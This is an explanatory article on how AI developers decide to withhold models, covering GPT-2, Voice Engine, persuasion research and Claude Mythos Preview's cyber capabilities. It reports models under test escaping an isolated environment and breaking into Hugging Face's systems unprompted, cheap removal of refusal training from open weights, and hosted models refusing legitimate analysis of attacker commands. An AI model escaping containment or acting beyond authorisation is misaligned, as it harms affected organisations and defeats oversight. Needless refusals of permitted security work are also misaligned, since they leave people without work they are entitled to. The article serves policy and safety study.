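# Withholding advanced AI models from public release: how the decisions are made and judged

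## Ways to release or withhold an AI model

Withholding an AI model means keeping a finished model from the general public, whether or not selected users can use it. AI developers have done this since at least 2019, when OpenAI, the US company that later made ChatGPT, held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of automated disinformation. In 2026 its competitor Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public over cybersecurity concerns. The US government has also taken part in such decisions since June 2026. In a related practice, staged release, developers release a model in steps, by size, feature or user group, with a review between steps.

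How much control a developer keeps depends mostly on who holds the model's weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a file of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most commercial developers offer "hosted" models, which means they keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to them over the internet.

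### Five forms of release

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a hosted model: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, and retire the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accordingly treats the public release of the weights as the critical boundary.

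| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and automated systems | All use, provided it logs its own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Restricted access | Organisations or people whom the developer or a government has approved | Requests and answers from known recipients | It can adjust safeguards for each recipient, suspend one, or end the programme |
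| General release behind misuse classifiers | Any paying or registered customer | Requests, answers and the classifiers' alerts | It can tighten or loosen the classifiers, close accounts, or withdraw the model |
| General release with few limits | Any paying or registered customer | Requests and answers, with fewer automatic alerts | It can add classifiers later, close accounts, or withdraw the model |
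| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the model | Only use on its own servers | It can publish a newer version, but cannot alter or recall existing copies |

A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. Such safeguards on hosted models also block some legitimate work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was investigating a break-in. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's real commands, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

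One model can fit two rows of the table at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an arrangement in which users who have passed a review get the full model through a separate, secured connection, while everyone else gets a version without the dangerous ability. A headline saying that a company has "released" a model may therefore not make clear whether the public has access to that ability.

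Withdrawing a hosted model only stops future use. A customer who has already obtained a working attack program, or ten thousand fake reviews, keeps them. People can also get around the host's controls. Commey lists theft of the weights, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers.

Developers who release a model's weights permanently lose control of it. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. A model's size offers some protection, because large models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, needs at least 64 specialised processors according to the developer's guidance, so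 most people who can download it cannot run it. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model once and republish the result for everybody else.

Developers of open-weight models can still stage a release before publishing the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote the document, so the company is describing its own conduct.

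### Basic cybersecurity terms and three paths to harm

Suppose a water company's engineers log in from home through a program bought from a software firm. A mistake in the program lets anyone log in without a password by typing an extremely long user name. The mistake is a vulnerability, a software flaw that someone can abuse. A short script that sends the long user name and opens a session is an exploit, working code that abuses the flaw. The software firm's corrected version is a patch. The flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it, because the defenders have had zero days to prepare.

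To find out whether an AI model could carry out a whole attack on the water company, testers would build a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model can try every step without touching real equipment. This one would include a login server, some office computers and a fake pump controller.

The most direct harm comes from attacks made before a patch takes effect. An attacker could ask a model to find a flaw in widely used software and write an exploit, then use it before the software firm knows about the flaw. The danger continues after the patch is published, because customers install patches late or never, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the firm repaired. Commey notes that a patch protects only after someone has checked it, rolled it out and kept it working. The same model may speed up finding flaws and writing patches, but it does not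 make a hospital install them promptly. Defenders have a head start if they get a capability before attackers can obtain something similar, but this helps only if they finish the slower work of checking and installing patches in that time.

Fake content causes harm through its volume. Someone running an influence campaign can ask a model for several thousand versions of a false story, each in a different voice, and post them through invented accounts. Writers' wages used to limit the size of such campaigns, and repeated wording used to expose them, but a model can produce varied text cheaply. A company that hosts a model can mark its output as machine-made and close the accounts making the requests. Tse and colleagues note that users of a model with open weights can run it without the marking or train the marking out, which leaves platforms and fact-checkers with fewer ways to identify the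 content.

OpenAI no longer treats this second danger as grounds for withholding a model in the way it did with GPT-2. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for assessing severe risks before release, excludes persuasion because the harm does not fit its definition of severe, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, does cover manipulation, but argues that monitoring after release usually works better against it than testing before release.

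An attack on a bank or utility takes many steps. In the water company's case, the attacker gets in through the login flaw, copies passwords from an office computer, moves from machine to machine without setting off alarms, and reaches the computer that controls the pumps. At a bank, the final target would be the payment system. Each step used to need a skilled person, and the attack failed if any step did. The worry is that one of the most capable models could carry out every step, against many targets at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far lower than in the *Preparedness Framework*. A successful attack on one large utility might reach that threshold.

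### Steps in a release decision

A developer that follows a published safety policy goes through roughly six steps, though the order varies and some run in parallel. It tests the model, compares the results with a capability threshold, tests the safeguards, estimates the marginal risk, chooses the form of release and the recipients, and sets a review date. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

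Testers try to find out the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and gives it the best available tools. The company treats each result as a minimum, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, along with their account of the risks and safeguards.

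OpenAI compares a model's cybersecurity capabilities with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. These definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs all the evidence rather than test scores alone, and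 OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

Developers then need to test the safeguards themselves. OpenAI describes three arguments that a model is safe from malicious users: they cannot get dangerous help from it, monitors will catch them before they do much damage, or the people with access will not misuse it. The third is the argument for restricted access, and it depends on how well the developer has vetted the people it gives access to. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or vet users, so protection against misuse depends almost entirely on safety training, which an attacker can undo.

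Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with the tools available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives search engines as one point of comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, uses the tools of 2021. A developer that compares a new model with those tools will find more added risk than one that compares it with a rival's recent model.

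How much a release adds to a group's abilities also depends on the group. Commey assumes that a group finds an adequate substitute elsewhere at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing a model whose usefulness to the group is *q* therefore adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to its capability at that date. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and a horizon of one year, release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness to the attackers and about 50% to the defenders. Casual attackers, who have almost no other source, gain nearly all of it. Nobody has measured the real rates, so these percentages can't be applied to an actual release, but they do show how one could add little to the abilities of a foreign intelligence service and a lot to those of an amateur.

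Judging releases by their marginal risk can also weaken safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that when each release is judged against the last one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

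Tse and colleagues sort candidates for open-weight release into three zones. They recommend full publication if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, staged or restricted release if the risk is tolerable only with added measures, and suspension if the model crosses a red line. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both.

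Setting a review date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect and prevents a release from relying on old tests. A developer can also have certain events trigger a review. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training data, attached tools or form of release changes materially. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

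### Misuse, unauthorised action and use inside the company

All three paths to harm above begin with a person who wants to do damage. Developers have also held models back because the model itself took actions nobody had authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently in connection with the test they were taking, although no user had asked them to. Developers guard against misuse by checking customers and blocking requests. They guard against unauthorised actions by limiting what the model can reach, monitoring what it does, and trying to train it to stay within its instructions.

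Withholding a model works far better against misuse than against a model that oversteps its instructions. If only fifty vetted organisations have the model, most criminals can't use it. But a model can overstep its instructions wherever it runs, including on its developer's own network, and the Hugging Face break-in involved no publicly available version of any model. The two dangers can also overlap. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how an employee with bad intentions, or an outsider who breaks in, could use an unreleased and unguarded model for an attack.

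Companies may make heavy use of models they withhold from the public. They use unreleased models to write software, run experiments and help build their successors. Transformer reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure separates released from unreleased models, but both give an idea of how much work AI systems do inside these companies. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with a safety review before a model enters it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

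## GPT-2: held back over disinformation in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and produce abusive social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

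OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI worried more about how cheaply GPT-2 could produce text than about the text's quality, since someone running a disinformation campaign can throw away the bad passages.

### Four releases in nine months

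OpenAI released the larger versions in steps over the rest of the year. Its first announcements gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions than later ones did, so older articles may call the smallest the 117-million-parameter model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons for releasing this version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while OpenAI withheld the larger ones |
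| May | 355 million | The risk was much lower than with the largest version, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had seen little evidence of misuse and many useful applications, and had consulted research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | The August reasons still held, and determined groups could replicate the model anyway |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the aim of holding GPT-2 back as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first.

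### What the research partners found

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research partners under legal agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the partners' early results alongside OpenAI's own tests.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed the model's news stories. They had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real newspaper's figure. In August OpenAI had reported a somewhat wider gap from the same research, with 72% of one group finding the machine-written articles credible, against 83%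 for real ones.

Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected, because a large campaign would probably not have an editor checking every story. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest version to the largest. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and nobody wrote that they suspected a machine had written it. The surveys did not measure whether reading a story changed anyone's opinion.

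Detection software worked well in OpenAI's tests, but not well enough for a large platform. A simple detector distinguished human text from GPT-2 text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest version. If a platform carried a million human posts and 1,000 GPT-2 posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both would catch 950 of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag 50,000 human ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It recommended that platforms also look at signs other than the text, such as writing speed and the number of accounts sharing an internet address.

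Fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it further on a narrower set of texts, made its output harder to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method fell from around 84% to 76%.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tried the same thing with propaganda. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on right-wing extremist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The right-wing version produced a warning about Islam taking power in Europe, and the Marxist-Leninist one produced an attack on reactionary politics in the workers' movement. Software that grouped the texts by topic mostly separated the four ideologies. Some passages were self-contradictory, including one from the right-wing version that called for the destruction of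 Christianity. The researchers had not yet tested whether extremists or ordinary readers would find the texts convincing. An existing detector missed most of the texts, but it rarely flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network would be grounds for suspicion. Anyone who had downloaded a version of GPT-2 could have repeated the experiment without OpenAI knowing.

OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups, and knew that several governments had experimented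 with GPT-2 and similar models.

This is weak evidence that withholding worked. Criminals may have stayed away because the best version was unavailable, or because GPT-2 was not worth the trouble. The second explanation looks more likely for the later months, because from August anyone could download a smaller version whose stories readers found nearly as credible as the largest version's, and by November OpenAI had still seen no significant move towards misuse.

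### Critics and replications

Academic researchers mostly disliked the decision. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some of their posts. The machine-learning professor Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its work. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called GPT-2 good work but thought that withholding it exaggerated its importance and prevented replication. Others defended OpenAI. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered how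 people might misuse their models.

OpenAI had answered some of this in advance. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and pointed out that biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had long argued about when to publish dangerous results. The partnerships gave some outside researchers access, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI had to negotiate every agreement in detail and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

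Some critics thought release would make people safer. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, found that GROVER was also the best detector of its own articles, and concluded that publishing large generators would help defenders. OpenAI replied that publication also helps attackers and that no detector is perfect. OpenAI's results also differed from the GROVER finding. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, and beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2.

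OpenAI's delay could keep a model like GPT-2 from the public only while everyone else who could build one also held back. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The developers of GROVER and the company Hugging Face also withheld some of their models. But Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published a similar model in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. They did so partly to show that it could be done.

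Later developers who tried staged release had even less time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer, Stability AI, first offered only as a hosted model in 2022. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Voice Engine

In March 2024 OpenAI withheld another system, Voice Engine, over the danger of fakes. Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it in products, but only with voices it had chosen. It used recordings of professional actors for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023 and for six preset voices it offered to software developers that November. OpenAI withheld the ability to copy any voice a customer wanted.

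According to BGR, which cites the news site TechCrunch, OpenAI planned to open voice copying to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI had already set prices, but it postponed the launch. On 29 March it published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which presented the system as a small preview for selected testers. OpenAI mentioned the risk of imitated voices in an election year. Thousands of voters in New Hampshire had just received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice, Fortune (2024) reported. The testers agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent. Several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of it to the general public, so the restriction kept OpenAI's product out of impersonation schemes, but people could still buy the technology elsewhere.

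After the preview, OpenAI did not go ahead with the wide launch it had prepared. In December 2025 it announced broader access to a product called Custom Voices (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI was thus again offering customers made-to-order voices less than two years after it had refused to release them widely, though the shared name does not prove that the product runs on Voice Engine.

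### Persuasion in developers' safety policies

OpenAI made persuasion part of its formal release process in December 2023, when it listed persuasion among the dangers to track in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. A model would have reached the top risk level, Critical, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion was not severe enough. Persuasion would also have difficulty meeting the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because disinformation can take years to damage trust in elections. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of dangers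 that need more research, which does include nuclear and radiological risks.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supports technical standards for labelling where content comes from. These measures may reduce harm, but they mostly limit how people use a model after its release. The framework no longer requires OpenAI to withhold a model because of a high score on a persuasion test.

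Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that society's need to respond does not excuse the developer. He had considered covering persuasion a strength of the framework's first version, because other developers' frameworks left it out.

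Some policies have since moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. OpenAI still assesses manipulation under its framework for regulators, although its policy for severe risks leaves it out.

### Evidence on persuasion in 2026

The best evidence on how persuasive AI models have become came after OpenAI made this change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers first circulated the study in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later added a follow-up survey. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funded the study.

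In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

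| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters became slightly more persuasive, though the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI system still led by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it sent nearly 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

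The extra length let the AI system make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. For disinformation, this is probably the study's most worrying result, because it suggests that a campaign gains little by sticking to the truth.

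The fourth experiment tested whether AI systems can also change what people do. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude increased them by about 21 pence.

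Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to Claude about the charity were no more generous when they received a new bonus. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, and a real campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

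The evidence for this danger has grown since 2019, but the danger now plays a smaller role in release decisions. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it might produce believable stories, and saw no one running a campaign with it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion and real donations, and cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The models they used in their study, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, were already available to anyone.

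OpenAI can still argue that a shift of two points after several months falls far short of its definition of severe harm. That is a reasonable argument against withholding a model over persuasion alone, especially when competitors sell equally persuasive ones, but a weaker argument for leaving persuasion off the list of dangers that need more research. The effect of repeated conversations could matter a great deal in a close election. The experiment with slower, shorter messages also suggests that, instead of withholding a model, the company hosting it could limit the length and speed of its replies in political conversations.

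## Claude Mythos Preview: why it was not released

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software and written working exploits for them. This was a more specific reason than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2, when it did not know what people would do with believable text that was easy to produce. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that selling access to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software.

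According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. It was Anthropic's first such review before widespread internal use. On 7 April the company announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic made the decision itself, after outside testers, including government organisations, had tried the model.

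### Anthropic's tests

The clearest comparison with an earlier model came from tests on Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages. Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them, and produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

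For this test, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 found into 50 categories and ran five trials from each, 250 in all. In each trial, the model had to decide which flaws were worth pursuing and then write an exploit that copied a secret file to another folder, which code in a web page should never be able to do. Mythos Preview's 181 successes probably came from these 250 trials, which would be a success rate of 72%.

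The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some defences, including the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Almost all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever category the model started from, so the figure of 181 is better evidence that the model can exploit flaws reliably than that it can exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It exploited four different flaws overall, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

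In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. They graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and took full control of ten fully patched programs. That is about one entry point in 700, but the model had a single try at each, and an attacker may need only one success.

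Older benchmarks had become too easy to be useful. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition exercises, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic therefore tested the model on finding zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities, in real software, because it could not have memorised these from its training data. The testers placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model in parallel on different files, then used another copy to check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

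Carlini and colleagues published the cost of some of this work. The Linux exploit in the table used flaws that were already public and patched, while the other two entries were searches for new flaws.

| Software | Work done | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings |
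| FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit, and several more important ones |
| Linux, an operating system | One exploit, in under a day | Under $2,000 | Full control of a machine for a user with limited rights |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to spend something closer to the $20,000 total, which a small criminal group could afford.

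The model did not need an expert to direct it. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain file servers. It worked for several hours with no human help after the first request. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it for similar attacks in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

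Mythos Preview also failed at some important tasks. After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them that way. Its only successful attacks on Linux required an existing account on the machine. It found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers' systems, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

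Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, most of which no person had checked. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the rest would include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities if the model's ratings were equally accurate for them. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the model's ratings could be less accurate for the unreviewed reports.

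### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute reported separate tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On easier tasks, it was not far ahead of its competitors. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes its accuracy at several difficulty levels as similar to that of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

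Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in long attacks. The institute had built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

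The range was easier to attack than many real networks. It had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. At a company that monitors its network, an alert could lead defenders to stop an attack before it was finished. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the exercise did not test whether it could get in from outside. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

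A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment, much like the water company described earlier. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test did not show whether it could attack industrial controls. Other outside testers told Anthropic that the model could not find a new way out of an isolated environment that they had configured properly and patched.

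These results were out of date within weeks. The institute had limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In February the institute had estimated that AI systems' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, but it was unclear whether progress had sped up or jumped once.

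### From the results to the decision

Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. A maintainer who learns of a flaw can often fix it without seeing an exploit, but an attacker still has to write one, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks. A model that finds many flaws but can rarely exploit them therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

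Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 in almost these terms a month earlier. Attackers with access to Mythos Preview would no longer have needed scarce experts to write their exploits. Professional security testers told Anthropic that the model wrote some exploits in hours that would have taken them weeks.

Releasing the model publicly would have endangered people even where a patch already existed. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half. Much of the damage from cyberattacks comes from known flaws. If an attacker can turn a newly published patch into an exploit within a day, a company that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month.

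Anthropic still expected AI systems to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed many random inputs into software to find crashes. Security researchers once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard way of protecting open-source software. Anthropic was concerned about the period before defenders had adapted, and hoped that restricted access would give the maintainers of important software a head start before similar models became widely available.

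This still does not explain why Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, since Anthropic could have released it with misuse classifiers. It had classifiers for three kinds of request: those that are almost always malicious, such as asking for a computer worm; those that are risky but have legitimate uses, such as asking for an exploit; and those that are mostly harmless, such as asking the model to look for vulnerabilities. For the approved partners, the classifiers monitored use but blocked nothing. Anthropic said that in a general release it would block the first kind of request and most of the second.

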